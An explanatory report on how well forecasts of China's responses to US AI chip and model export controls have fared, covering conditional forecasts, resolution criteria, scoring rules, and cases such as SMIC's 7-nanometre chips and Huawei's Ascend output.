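# How well rivals' responses to AI policy moves have been forecast, and how to forecast them better

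## What a forecast of a rival's response is, and the policy moves it is tested on

In October 2022 the United States barred exporters from sending China the most advanced AI chips, or the machines for making them, without a government licence. Officials who make such a move have to predict whether China will build its own chips, smuggle in foreign ones, retaliate against American companies, or bargain.

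A forecast of a rival's response is a judgement about how the rival will respond to a policy move, written down as a probability so that somebody can check it later. The rival is whichever government or company competes with the one making the move. Since 2022 the mover has usually been the United States and the rival China, and most of the cases with both a prediction and an outcome are Chinese responses to American moves.

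### Forecasts, threats and arguments

The official needs a conditional forecast, which is the probability of an outcome assuming that a stated event, here a policy move, happens. Spokojny (2022), in *Forecasting in Policymaking*, treats every policy decision as an if/then bet that the move will change the course of events. To estimate how much the move would change the outcome, the official also needs a forecast of the same outcome assuming the government does not make the move. The two forecasts form a conditional pair.

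A plain forecast has no "if" in it, and so it mixes up two uncertainties: whether the move will come, and what the rival will do either way. Suppose forecasters put 20% on a new American chip control this year, 70% on a Chinese export ban if the control comes, and 10% on the same ban if it doesn't. The plain forecast of a ban is then

(0.2 × 0.7) + (0.8 × 0.1) = 0.22.

An official who sees only the 22% may conclude that a ban is unlikely. So it is, but mainly because the control is unlikely. If the official goes ahead, the relevant number is 70%. (Even the gap between 70% and 10% need not be the effect of the control, since governments tend to tighten controls when relations are already bad.)

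A threat also differs from a forecast, because a rival who makes one wants to change the mover's mind and may not intend to follow through. CNA's *China slams new US chip curbs, vows 'necessary measures'* (2026) has a typical example in its headline. The phrase "necessary measures" gives no date, no probability and no indication of what the measures are. A forecaster should treat a threat as evidence and ask how often that government has carried out similar ones.

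A policy argument is a case for or against making the move, and it nearly always includes a forecast. *Balancing the Ledger*, a study of the first year of chip controls by the think tank CSIS, quotes Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary who oversaw the first controls, on their aims. She said that in "five or six years" the United States would "have achieved a lot of that". Nobody could mark that prediction right or wrong, because "a lot" is undefined. The study calls the idea that America and its allies can significantly slow Chinese chipmaking "a hypothesis—nothing more". Agreement on the forecast wouldn't settle the argument, because two people can both expect harsh retaliation and still disagree about whether the control is worth it.

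Spokojny proposes breaking a policy into the steps that must all happen for it to succeed, and estimating the probability of each. For a chip control, the steps might be that allied governments adopt matching rules, smuggling stays small, Chinese factories fail to replace the restricted chips, and Chinese AI developers end up with less computing power than they would have had otherwise. Several of these probabilities are forecasts of how someone will respond to the policy.

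A base rate is how often an outcome followed in comparable past cases. If a government answered three of its rival's last ten trade restrictions with an export ban, the base rate is 30%, and a forecaster would start there before adjusting for whatever is different about the eleventh. Most of the difficulty is in deciding which past cases are comparable. Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Of all the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives 70%, about seven in ten happen. A single forecast can't show whether someone is well calibrated, because an event may fail to happen even if 70% was the right probability.

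How well conditional forecasting works for policy is uncertain. Spokojny, who advocates it, conceded that nobody had rigorously studied its effectiveness.

### Chips, factories and the machines inside them

An AI chip is a processor that does many simple calculations at once. Developers use thousands of these chips to train a model and to run it for users. The American company Nvidia designs the chips most relevant here. American rules have at times kept its powerful H100 and H200 chips out of China, and Nvidia designed the weaker H20 for the Chinese market. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) estimates that the H200 is about six times as powerful as the H20.

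Nvidia designs its chips and sends the designs to a foundry, a factory that manufactures chips for other companies. The leading foundry is TSMC in Taiwan, and China's largest is SMIC. The industry grades factories by "node", a figure in nanometres that once measured part of the transistor and now mostly labels a generation of technology, with smaller figures for newer generations. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked beside the processor and supplies data fast enough to keep it from sitting idle. South Korean companies make most of this memory.

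The critical machine in a chip factory is the lithography tool, which uses light to print the circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet light, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells machines that use it. Older deep ultraviolet machines can print finer patterns than usual, though not the finest, if the factory exposes the same wafer several times, but this takes longer and spoils more chips. Other machines deposit material, etch it away, clean the wafer and inspect the result. American and Japanese companies dominate the markets for many of these machines, and CSIS noted that Japan has a total or near-total monopoly on some of them.

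Only a few countries control any given step because mastering it took decades of research and a steady income from customers, and at many steps only a handful of companies survived. A newcomer has to match all of the steps, since a factory with an excellent etching machine but no lithography can't make chips.

That concentration makes a control effective, but it also means that Washington rarely controls the whole chokepoint alone. As of late 2023, according to CSIS, Japan required licences for 23 types of technology without singling out China, and Dutch controls covered only a small number of products. A forecast about China therefore often depends on a forecast of what the Dutch or Japanese government will do. Even under the American rules, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*, China could still get some advanced chips under licence, some tools,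 computing power from third parties, older-generation technology and open-source work.

### Model weights

Governments can also try to control the AI model itself. A model consists largely of its weights, the numbers set during training, and whoever has the weights can run the model. The weights fit in a file, so a thief can copy them or a developer can give them away. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download.

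With most commercial models, the developer instead keeps the weights on its own machines, and customers send requests and receive answers over the internet. A customer in another country can use the model without having a copy of it. Whether that counts as an export became an urgent legal question in 2026.

### How an export licence works

An export control is a legal requirement to get a government licence before supplying listed goods, technology or services abroad. In the United States, the authority to impose these controls comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Act gives it to the President, who exercises it mainly through the Commerce Department, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision from GAO, Congress's audit office. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the controls.

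The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can put an item on its control list, put a customer on its Entity List of restricted organisations, or restrict a particular use. A seller whose deal falls under any of these restrictions must apply for a licence, and BIS reviews the application under a standard it has announced in advance. Its *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) shows how much the standard matters. Sales to Chinese-owned factories making advanced chips (for processors, roughly the 16- or 14-nanometre node and below) faced a "presumption of denial", while BIS would consider sales to multinationals' factories in China case by case.

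So the government can allow or block exports without changing the list. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved the H200 from presumption of denial to case-by-case review for China, though the chip still needed a licence. A forecaster has to specify whether the "if" in a forecast means a change in the rule, a granted licence or a delivered chip, because these can be months apart and the later steps may never happen.

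Under its foreign direct product rules, BIS also claims authority to require licences for certain items that companies abroad make with American technology, even if those items never enter the United States. In December 2024 it added two such rules for chipmaking equipment and extended its claim to some foreign machines that contain American chips, however few (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls*, 2024).

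The bureau can also tell a single company by letter that it needs a licence. Commerce sent such a letter in June 2026 to Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two new features of the letter. Commerce appeared to treat a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology, and it treated remote access as an export, although BIS opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 had suggested otherwise.

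### The moves

The table lists the moves against which later sections check predictions.

| Date | Move |
|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | The US requires licences for advanced AI chips, and for tools used in advanced chip factories, going to China. |
| 17 October 2023 | The US tightens the chip limits and applies them to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world. |
| November 2023 | Britain hosts the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park, and invites China. |
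| May 2024 | South Korea and Britain host the second summit, in Seoul. |
| 2 December 2024 | The US controls 24 more types of chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory, and adds 140 organisations to the Entity List. |
| January 2025 | The US issues the AI diffusion rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and the weights of the most advanced models. |
| February 2025 | France hosts the AI Action Summit in Paris. |
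| April 2025 | The US blocks sales of the H20 to China. |
| May 2025 | The US announces that it will not enforce the AI diffusion rule. |
| July 2025 | The US says it will license H20 sales after all. |
| 8 December 2025 | President Trump announces that Nvidia may sell the H200 to China, with a 25% fee to the US government. |
| February 2026 | India hosts the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. |
| 12 June 2026 | The US orders Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. |
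| 19 November 2026 | The US requires licences for chips in data centres that provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. |

The October 2023 package of export controls largely repaired the first, from October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) announced that a test based partly on how fast chips exchange data would be replaced with one that also counted performance per unit of area, to "preempt future workarounds". The December 2024 package built on both. Each of the later two was partly a reaction to what China and its suppliers had done about the one before, so a forecaster who counts the three as separate cases for a base rate has fewer than three independent observations.

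GAO found in May 2026 that Commerce had stopped enforcing the diffusion rule a year earlier but had never repealed it. The November 2026 rule formally repealed most of it, including the control on model weights, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's briefing *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Anyone who had forecast what would follow "if the United States repeals the rule" would have seen that condition met only eighteen months after companies had stopped having to obey the rule.

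The US reversed its policy on the H20 in three months, according to Built In's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China*. The H200 decision was a bigger concession because the chip is much more powerful, and it also came in stages. The law firm Pillsbury dates the announcement to 8 December 2025 and the implementing rule to 15 January 2026.

The June 2026 order was the shortest-lived move. It covered foreign nationals both inside the United States and abroad, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* that it had to switch off both models for every customer to comply. Two weeks later, Commerce exempted some trusted partners for Mythos 5. It lifted all the restrictions on 30 June (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). The restrictions lasted eighteen days, which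 gave rivals very little time to respond in a way that an outsider could measure.

November's rule addressed a gap in the earlier ones. Those controlled physical chips, so a Chinese company could rent time on chips in, say, Malaysia without importing any. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around the existing restrictions this way ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). The rule requires a licence starting at 12 million points of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. An H200 scores a little under 16,000, so the threshold is about 760 of them. Morrison Foerster adds that the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia,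 Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many American-owned buyers, and that data centres already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. That period runs into February 2027, so most forecasts about this rule can't be checked yet.

The list includes summits because inviting a rival is also a policy move. The host government has to guess whether the rival will come, whether it will sign anything, and whether it will keep to what it signs.

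### Four kinds of response

Indigenization means replacing restricted foreign technology with domestic products, as when a Chinese company designs its own AI chip or a Chinese factory buys a Chinese etching machine. Circumvention means obtaining the restricted technology despite the control, by smuggling it or by renting it where the rule does not apply. Smuggling is illegal, but renting was often legal, or at least not clearly illegal. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's current claims about the legality of earlier arrangements "contestable."

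Retaliation is a measure a state takes to hurt another state in return, such as an export ban or legal action against foreign firms. Cooperation means the rival negotiates, accepts limits of its own or joins a common statement, whether because it shares the other state's worry or because it wants something in exchange.

A rival can do several of these at once, as China did after the October 2022 controls. Within about a year, CSIS had listed heavy state investment in domestic chipmaking, smuggling through shell companies, and new licensing requirements on exports of two metals that chipmakers need. It also listed China's rush to stockpile foreign machines before allied controls took full effect. This buying was mostly lawful and doesn't fit any of the four categories well.

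The probabilities of the four responses therefore don't have to add up to 100%. A forecaster can reasonably give a 90% chance of some smuggling and a 60% chance of some retaliation in the same year. The responses also affect one another. A company that can rent good foreign chips has less reason to put up with worse domestic ones, and a government may impose an export ban mainly to have something to trade away in talks. Each kind of response needs a separate forecast, because "How will China respond?" is too vague to assign a probability to.

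## Writing the forecast so that it can be scored

To turn "How will China respond?" into a forecast, somebody has to write down what would count as each answer. Forecasters use these written rules, called resolution criteria, to decide by a set date and from a named source whether the forecast came true. *Question writing and submission guidelines*, from the public forecasting website Metaculus, includes a test from the psychologist Philip Tetlock. A question needs more work if someone who could see the future would still have to ask what a word in it means. "Will Country X be at war with Country Y?" fails this test because countries now rarely declare war and often call their wars something else.

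### Wording both halves of the pair

Suppose an American official is considering new controls on chipmaking tools and worries that China will cut off supplies of some metal. The official could ask:

> If the US Bureau of Industry and Security publishes a rule in March 2027 that newly requires a licence to export any type of chipmaking tool to China, will China's Ministry of Commerce announce, between 1 March and 30 September 2027, a new ban or licence requirement on exports to the United States of at least one metal that it was not restricting on 28 February? The answer will be taken from the ministry's published announcements, or from a Reuters report of the announcement if the ministry's website is unavailable.

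The move is the publication of a rule, so a speech promising one or a quiet refusal of licences wouldn't count. The actor is a single ministry, since "China" could also mean a provincial government or a customs officer holding up a shipment. The response is a new export restriction, the measure is the number of newly restricted metals, and the threshold is one. If the Chinese government opened an antitrust case against Nvidia instead, the answer would be No. That would still be retaliation, so an official worried about it needs a separate question.

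The other half of the pair has the same wording, except that it begins "If the Bureau does not publish such a rule between 1 and 31 March 2027". The response has fixed calendar dates because "within 90 days of the rule" has no meaning if there is no rule. But if the ministry restricted a metal on 2 March and the Americans published their rule on 30 March, fixed dates would count the restriction as a response to a rule that hadn't been published yet. Keeping the window for the move short makes that unlikely.

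The source chosen to decide a question can make it resolve No even when the event happens. Gil, in *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, describes a market on whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. North Korea did, but the market resolved No because the rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which wouldn't give it. Gil calls such a question misaligned, because its criteria are clear enough but don't match what people wanted to know. *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* describes a similar problem in a market on American student debt, where traders lost money because the rules counted only relief by law or executive order, and the government used neither. Forecasts of retaliation can have the same problem, because a government can usually choose among several legal instruments that do similar damage.

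Sometimes the source a question relies on has no data. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, had AI agents write 1,499 questions. A human forecaster checked 100 of them and threw out three, all because the required data didn't exist. In one case, a US government shutdown had stopped its collection. They estimate that about 4% of their questions are unusable, compared with a historical rate of about 8% at Metaculus. Even careful question writers should expect to lose some questions, so an important forecast needs a fallback source.

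### Rewriting "China is not going to give up"

Most published predictions about rivals have none of this. A few days after the October 2022 controls, CSIS's *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI* included the sentence "China is not going to give up." It is hard to describe a future in which that would be wrong. It would hold if Chinese factories caught up with TSMC, and also if they fell ten years behind while the government kept subsidising them. The nearby suggestion that China "may now focus" on older chips is even harder to prove wrong, because "may" allows for China not doing so.

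The same passage contains facts from which a forecaster could have built something better. CSIS reported that Shenzhen's government was already subsidising companies that bought Chinese or open-source alternatives to American chip-design software. It also reported that China's share of the world's chipmaking capacity had grown from 9% in 2011 to 16% in 2021. Someone writing in October 2022 could have asked:

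- By 31 December 2023, will at least three other Chinese city or provincial governments publish similar subsidy schemes on their websites?
- At the end of 2025, will factories in China have at least 20% of the world's chipmaking capacity, by the same measure that gave 16% for 2021?
- By 31 December 2024, will TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart to study them, report that a phone on general sale contains a processor that a mainland Chinese factory made at the 7-nanometre node or better?

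China could fail any of these tests, and it could easily pass one and fail another. The subsidy question is closest to what CSIS wrote, since giving up means no longer trying, but an official deciding on chip controls mostly wants to know whether China's efforts will succeed.

The capacity question's 20% threshold seems to be set at a sensible level, slightly above the old trend. At the previous decade's average pace of about 0.7 percentage points a year, the share would have reached nearly 19% in 2025. But China could pass 20% without producing a single additional AI chip, because the CSIS figure includes foreign-owned factories in China and most of the capacity makes older chips. The phone question gets closer to advanced manufacturing, but a factory can make a phone processor in small numbers and at a loss, so an official interested in AI would need another question about volume. A headline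 like "Will a Chinese firm order a large number of domestic AI chips?", from a Metaculus tournament, covers the right subject, and it becomes a usable question when the criteria specify how many chips and by when.

None of these questions can be half of a conditional pair for the October 2022 controls, because the United States had already imposed the controls when the questions were written. A forecaster would have had to write the pair beforehand.

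In *Future Indices*, Page, Aiken and Murdick (2020) use clusters of narrow questions to address broad claims. They describe Foretell, a forecasting project at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. To track "U.S.-China tensions", they chose four measures: trade between the two countries, one type of visa for Chinese nationals, American opinion of China, and Chinese incursions into Japanese airspace. For each, they compared the crowd's forecast with a projection of the past trend, then divided the gap by the width of the projection's 95% confidence interval. The crowd expected $505 billion of trade in 2021, $142 billion below the projection. The interval was $156 billion wide, so the score was 0.9.

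A simple average of the four scores is 0.6. If trade gets half the weight and the airspace incursions a tenth, the result is 0.8. Nobody can derive the right weights from the data, so it's worth showing the separate forecasts next to any average.

### A pair that Metaculus actually ran

Metaculus introduced conditional pairs in early 2023. Its *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023) explains that once the condition is settled, the site's staff score only the forecast that matches what happened. The other forecast is annulled, meaning it is never scored.

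One pair, from Metaculus' *Conditional Cup* (2023), concerned a rival's cooperation. The tournament had about 60 such questions and ran until the end of 2024. The condition was that the US government would ban the Chinese-owned video app TikTok or force its sale before 2025, and the outcome was a US-China treaty on AI. Forecasters gave the treaty a 1% chance if the condition was met and a 5% chance if it wasn't. The condition resolved Yes and there was no treaty, so Metaculus resolved the 1% forecast as No and annulled the 5% forecast.

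The 1% was a good forecast but not an impressive one, since almost anyone would have thought a treaty unlikely so soon. The 5% can't be checked, because it applied only if Washington left TikTok alone, which it didn't. That means the gap between the two numbers, which would interest policymakers most, can't be checked either. The forecasters apparently thought a treaty was five times as likely without the TikTok measure, but even if they were right, the measure might not be the cause of the difference. Only 11 people took part, so the numbers may also reflect the opinions of one or two of them.

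A long series of paired forecasts would help somewhat. If the same forecasters made 60 pairs, one could check whether their scored forecasts were well calibrated and, if so, put more trust in the forecasts that were annulled because their conditions weren't met. That would still mean using accuracy on one set of questions to infer accuracy on another.

The wording mattered too. Metaculus' *Will the United States government either ban TikTok or force a sale* resolved Yes for the period before 2025 because Congress had passed a law. As late as 17 January 2025, the ban was still two days from taking effect and no sale appeared imminent, according to the Associated Press' *Supreme Court upholds law banning TikTok* (2025). A forecaster who imagined the app disappearing from American phones and angering Beijing was predicting a different event from the one the question scored.

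Metaculus had two nearly identically worded questions about the US and China agreeing to a treaty that "controls or monitors AI development". *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development* required the two countries to sign it, and 19 forecasters gave that a 35% chance before 2030. *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* required them to become parties to it, and the forecast was 20%. The difference makes sense, because a president can sign a treaty that the Senate never approves, but with so few forecasters some of it could also be chance.

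Neither version would have counted the cooperation that did occur. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, describes this as their first substantive joint statement on the national-security risks of AI. The treaty question treated it the same as no statement at all, but a question about any joint statement at leader level would have counted it.

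### Scoring a forecast with several options

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared distance between the probabilities a forecaster gave and what happened. A lower score is better. For a single yes-or-no event, the forecaster takes the probability, subtracts 1 if the event happened or 0 if it didn't, and squares the result. The 1% treaty forecast scores (0.01 − 0)² = 0.0001.

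Under this rule, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Statisticians call such a rule proper. Suppose a forecaster believes that an export ban has a 70% chance. Saying 70% gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Saying 90% raises it to 0.25, which is worse. Rewarding forecasters in proportion to the probability they put on the right answer would not be proper, because a forecaster who believed 70% would do best by saying 100%.

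With several options, the forecaster does the same sum for each and adds them up. scoringrules' *The theory of proper scoring rules*, part of the manual for a software package, gives the formula as

Brier score = (p₁ − o₁)² + (p₂ − o₂)² + … + (pₖ − oₖ)²

where p is the probability of each option, and o is 1 for the option that happened and 0 for the rest. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 2.

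A useful example is Foretell's question about Chinese imports of chipmaking equipment, which opened in November 2020, two months after the United States restricted exports to SMIC, and closed on 1 March 2021. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *What will be the value, in dollars, of all Chinese imports* (2020) records the forecasts of 59 people, who divided their probability among five ranges for the value of imports in 2021. The criteria named United Nations trade data as the source and listed the customs codes that counted as chipmaking equipment. Their one small flaw was that a value of exactly $40 billion would have fallen into two ranges.

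Imports came in between $40 billion and $50 billion, a range to which the crowd had given 13%.

| Imports in 2021 | Crowd's probability | Squared distance | Running total of probability | Squared distance of running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $20 billion | 7% | 0.0049 | 7% | 0.0049 |
| $20–30 billion | 37% | 0.1369 | 44% | 0.1936 |
| $30–40 billion | 38% | 0.1444 | 82% | 0.6724 |
| $40–50 billion (happened) | 13% | 0.7569 | 95% | 0.0025 |
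| Over $50 billion | 5% | 0.0025 | 100% | 0 |
| Score | | 1.05 | | 0.87 |

The crowd's Brier score was about 1.05, worse than the 0.80 that someone who knew nothing would have scored by putting 20% on every range (4 × 0.2² + 0.8² = 0.80).

The Brier score doesn't account for the order of the ranges. Somebody certain of $30–40 billion would score 2, the same as somebody certain of less than $20 billion, though the first forecast was much closer. The ranked probability score corrects this by using running totals, shown in the last two columns. For each boundary, it compares the forecast probability of a value below that boundary with whether the value was below it. The first forecaster now scores 1 and the second scores 3. The crowd still does worse than equal odds, scoring 0.87 against 0.60, because it had put 82% on $40 billion or less.

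This was only one question, however, and Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* warns that a score on a single question means little. The comparison with equal odds also depends on how the question writer set the ranges. If the writer had split everything under $20 billion into several smaller ranges, equal odds would have given the right answer a lower probability.

The forecast was also not conditional, so a poor score could come from misjudging either Washington or China. The answer came in December 2022, too late to help anyone deciding on the October 2022 controls.

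### Judging predictions that came without numbers

Officials rarely record probabilities, so their predictions usually can't be given Brier scores. In *Strategy Is Only Partly an Illusion*, Friedman and Zeckhauser propose judging them by relative foresight, which is how well a decision-maker anticipated the consequences of a choice compared with other people who had similar information. This standard also accounts for how hard a prediction was, which Brier scores do not. A meteorologist who forecasts rain in the Atacama Desert will nearly always get a better Brier score than one on Mount Washington, where the weather is more changeable. Comparing each with colleagues at the same place removes that advantage.

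Friedman and Zeckhauser's example without agreed numbers is Anwar Sadat, the Egyptian president who attacked Israel in 1973. Most of his military advisers thought that war couldn't force Israel into concessions. Sadat was more hopeful, though one account puts his estimate of success no higher than 30%. The war did lead to concessions, so Friedman and Zeckhauser count the outcome in favour of his foresight. They don't conclude that he was right to start the war, which would require judging what the concessions were worth.

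The method can give someone a poor score for a decision that succeeded. Before the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden, President Obama put the chance that bin Laden was in the suspected compound at 50%. Advisers' estimates included 60%, 70%, 80% and 95%, and a team told to be sceptical said 40%. Obama's Brier score is 0.25 and the average of all six is 0.15, which puts him 0.74 standard deviations worse than average. The reverse happened with Afghanistan. Obama doubted that sending 30,000 more troops would work, approved it anyway, and proved more accurate than the generals who had asked for them.

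A single case is weak evidence about anybody, as Friedman and Zeckhauser stress, and people may say things they don't believe to protect themselves. The condition of "similar information" is also hard to meet. CSIS's 2022 analysis disagreed with critics who expected the chip restrictions to strengthen Chinese chip designers in the long run. Those critics were responding to a partial disclosure in September, before the government revealed the controls on chipmaking tools that CSIS was relying on. The two forecasts were about responses to different policies, so comparing their accuracy would be unfair.

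Hindsight is harder to remove. Someone who knows what Chinese factories achieved by 2026 will read that result into "China is not going to give up" and tend to choose a threshold that the result meets. The best protection is to have one person write the criteria from documents of the time and another look up the outcome. Memoirs need particular care. Friedman and Zeckhauser use Obama's 2020 memoir as evidence of doubts about the troop increase, reasoning that he was admitting to a questionable decision. A memoir in which someone claims to have foreseen a success would deserve less trust.

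Choosing which predictions to score can also make forecasters look better or worse than they are. Friedman and Zeckhauser note that scholars looking for errors of judgement overwhelmingly study policies that went badly, so they miss leaders who judged poorly but got lucky. Choosing the whole set of predictions before looking at any results avoids this problem. The equipment-import question, for instance, came from a group of questions that also covered Chinese chip imports and American exports of both chips and equipment, so a fair assessment of that crowd would have to include them all.

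## Estimating whether the rival will build its own chips

When the United States announced its chip controls in October 2022, analysts disagreed about whether China could make the chips it could no longer buy. Gregory Allen, who wrote CSIS's analysis that month, doubted it. The controls cut off China's access to the best AI chips, the software for designing them, the machines for making them, and the American parts for those machines. The one workaround Allen saw was for a Chinese company to design a chip with pirated older software and have a Chinese factory make it on older equipment. But the factories relied on American suppliers for spare parts and on-site help, and without these they might have to "slow or halt production". SMIC and the memory maker YMTC already had advanced production lines, but Allen thought other Chinese factories were unlikely to have them "anytime soon".

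The critics Allen was answering argued that blocking Nvidia's sales to China would strengthen Chinese chip design. Nvidia had 95% of China's AI chip sales, by one broker's estimate. Chinese designers couldn't win customers because their chips were worse, and they couldn't improve their chips because they had too few customers to fund the work. If the US government blocked Nvidia's sales, the critics reasoned, that money would go to Chinese designers, although Chinese data centres would suffer for a while. Allen called this reasoning sound but incomplete, because a designer with plenty of orders still needs somebody to make the chips.

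The two sides disagreed about whether a shortage of customers or of manufacturing capacity would hold China back. Neither gave a number or a firm date. In *Biden's Unprecedented Semiconductor Bet*, Sheehan (2022) treated the controls as a gamble that could fail.

Jon Bateman, who like Sheehan worked at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, predicted what Washington would do instead. Geopolitical Economy quotes an article in which Bateman wrote that officials' mindset "all but guarantees a continued march toward broad-based technological decoupling". His prediction looked right after the tighter controls of 2023 and 2024, worse in 2025, when the United States resumed licensing the H20, and better again in November 2026.

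### The Mate 60 and the licences

Huawei began selling its Mate 60 Pro phone in August 2023. SMIC had made the main processor at the 7-nanometre node in its Shanghai factory, although Washington had restricted that factory's purchases of advanced equipment before October 2022. The question suggested earlier, about a 7-nanometre phone processor by the end of 2024, would have resolved Yes more than a year before its deadline.

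*Tech War or Phony War?* (Fuller 2023) argues that China had not replaced much of the important foreign equipment. China's setback was smaller than expected because the Commerce Department kept approving export licences. A source close to American toolmakers told Fuller that officials were approving them widely, with little regard for their own technical standards. SMIC couldn't get licences for advanced machines for its Shanghai factory, so it ordered them for its older factories, even when only the Shanghai factory could plausibly use them. Outside vendors, some probably SMIC subsidiaries, ordered the spare parts.

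The text of the rules had holes too. Officials meant to control lithography machines that could print details of 45 nanometres or smaller, and they used a standard formula to work out which machines those were:

resolution = k₁ × wavelength ÷ lens size

Here k₁ stands for how blurry an image the factory can tolerate. The rule set it at 0.35. For the best deep ultraviolet machines, this gives 0.35 × 193 ÷ 1.35 = 50 nanometres, so the control didn't apply to them. According to Fuller, these machines can print details of 38 nanometres in practice. The government fixed the rule a year later.

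Fuller's explanation is persuasive about how SMIC kept going, but less so about the phone. American toolmakers' sales to China fell for most of the three quarters after the controls and surged only in July to September 2023, the quarter when the phone went on sale. A processor takes months to make, so the machines in that surge came too late for the first phones. TechInsights had also found a 7-nanometre SMIC chip in a Bitcoin-mining machine in July 2022, before the controls existed. SMIC could probably have made some 7-nanometre chips even under quite strict licensing, at least for a time. The licences gave it the means to make more of them and to keep the line in repair.

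YMTC is a rough comparison for SMIC, because Commerce treated it much more strictly. Fuller attributes this to YMTC's addition to the Entity List in December 2022, but that can't be the whole reason, since SMIC had been on the list since 2020. Fuller expected the strict treatment to stall China's progress in YMTC's type of memory. However, Downing (2026) reports in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that YMTC is now booming. This is only weak evidence against Fuller's forecast, because a worldwide memory shortage has pushed up prices, and a company can have a record year without making better chips.

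If Fuller is even mostly right, Allen's forecast should be judged differently. Allen assumed that officials would follow the "presumption of denial" they had announced. They didn't, so in the language of conditional pairs the forecast is closer to annulled than to wrong. But an official deciding on a control also has to forecast how strictly the government will apply it. Suppose that in October 2022 a forecaster gave strict licensing a 50% chance, and gave SMIC's advanced line an 80% chance of stopping within two years under strict licensing and a 10% chance under loose licensing. The overall chance of it stopping would then be 45%, so the line would probably keep running, even though the forecaster believes that strict licensing would probably stop it.

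Fuller made a forecast of this sort in November 2023, judging that strict licensing, or a middle course with some licences, was "much more likely" than a repeat of the recent loose licensing. Fuller expected strict licensing to eventually push SMIC back from 7 nanometres to 14, and the middle course to let it maintain and perhaps expand its 7-nanometre production. In 2026 SMIC still mass-produces 7-nanometre chips, using an improved process, according to the research group Epoch AI. That fits the middle course, but it also fits strict licensing combined with a large stock of machines, and Fuller set no date for the retreat to 14 nanometres.

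### Buying before the door closes

China certainly had a large stock of machines. Allen noticed in 2022 that it was buying far more equipment than its factories seemed to need, and said the consequences were "not yet clear". The buying continued into 2023. Japan and the Netherlands announced their own controls that spring, but Japan's took effect only in July and the Dutch ones only at the start of 2024. Chinese factories used the gap to order from ASML and Tokyo Electron as well as from the Americans. (The forecasters who had set China's 2021 equipment imports too low may have missed an earlier round of the same thing.)

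Chinese companies also stockpiled high-bandwidth memory. Before the United States restricted it in December 2024, they had built up more than 10 million foreign-made stacks, enough for one to two million of Huawei's AI chips by Epoch AI's estimate. These episodes aren't independent, but a forecaster should assume by default that Chinese companies will stockpile whenever they see a control coming. Chip output can then rise for a year or two afterwards, even if Chinese industry hasn't replaced the restricted imports.

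The better test of indigenization is whether factories buy Chinese machines when they have a choice, and by that test progress varied widely by type of machine. Fuller found that Chinese suppliers' share of the deposition equipment bought by domestic foundries rose from 8.5% in 2020 to 25% in the first ten months of 2022. At GTA, a foundry that makes older kinds of chip, Chinese suppliers had nearly 87% of the etching orders. In lithography, their share was close to zero. News reports repeatedly said that the Shanghai company SMEE was about to launch a 28-nanometre lithography machine, most recently by the end of 2023. Fuller advised caution because none of the earlier promises had put a machine in a working factory. Epoch AI now expects China to have its own advanced lithography machines only after 2030.

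Some of the more dramatic figures from this period measured the wrong thing. Reuters reported in October 2023 that Chinese toolmakers had won almost half of all orders in the first eight months of the year. Fuller checked the investment bank report behind the story and found that it counted machines rather than their value. It also left out most of the advanced factories, which were buying expensive foreign equipment. Someone who had forecast that China would supply half of its own chipmaking equipment by 2023 could have claimed success on this evidence, despite being badly wrong by value.

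### How many chips Huawei makes

Forecasts of Huawei's output are easier to check because they are numerical. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 of its Ascend AI chips that year. Private analysts expected several times as many. TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025) reports a prediction by Vijay Rakesh of Mizuho Securities, and the research firm SemiAnalysis published another in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*.

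| Year | Forecast of Ascend output | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | – | 507,000 (SemiAnalysis) |
| 2025 | At most 200,000 (Kessler, June 2025); 700,000 (Mizuho, May 2025); 805,000 (SemiAnalysis) | 800,000 (Epoch AI) |
| 2026 | 1.5 million (Epoch AI) | Not yet known |
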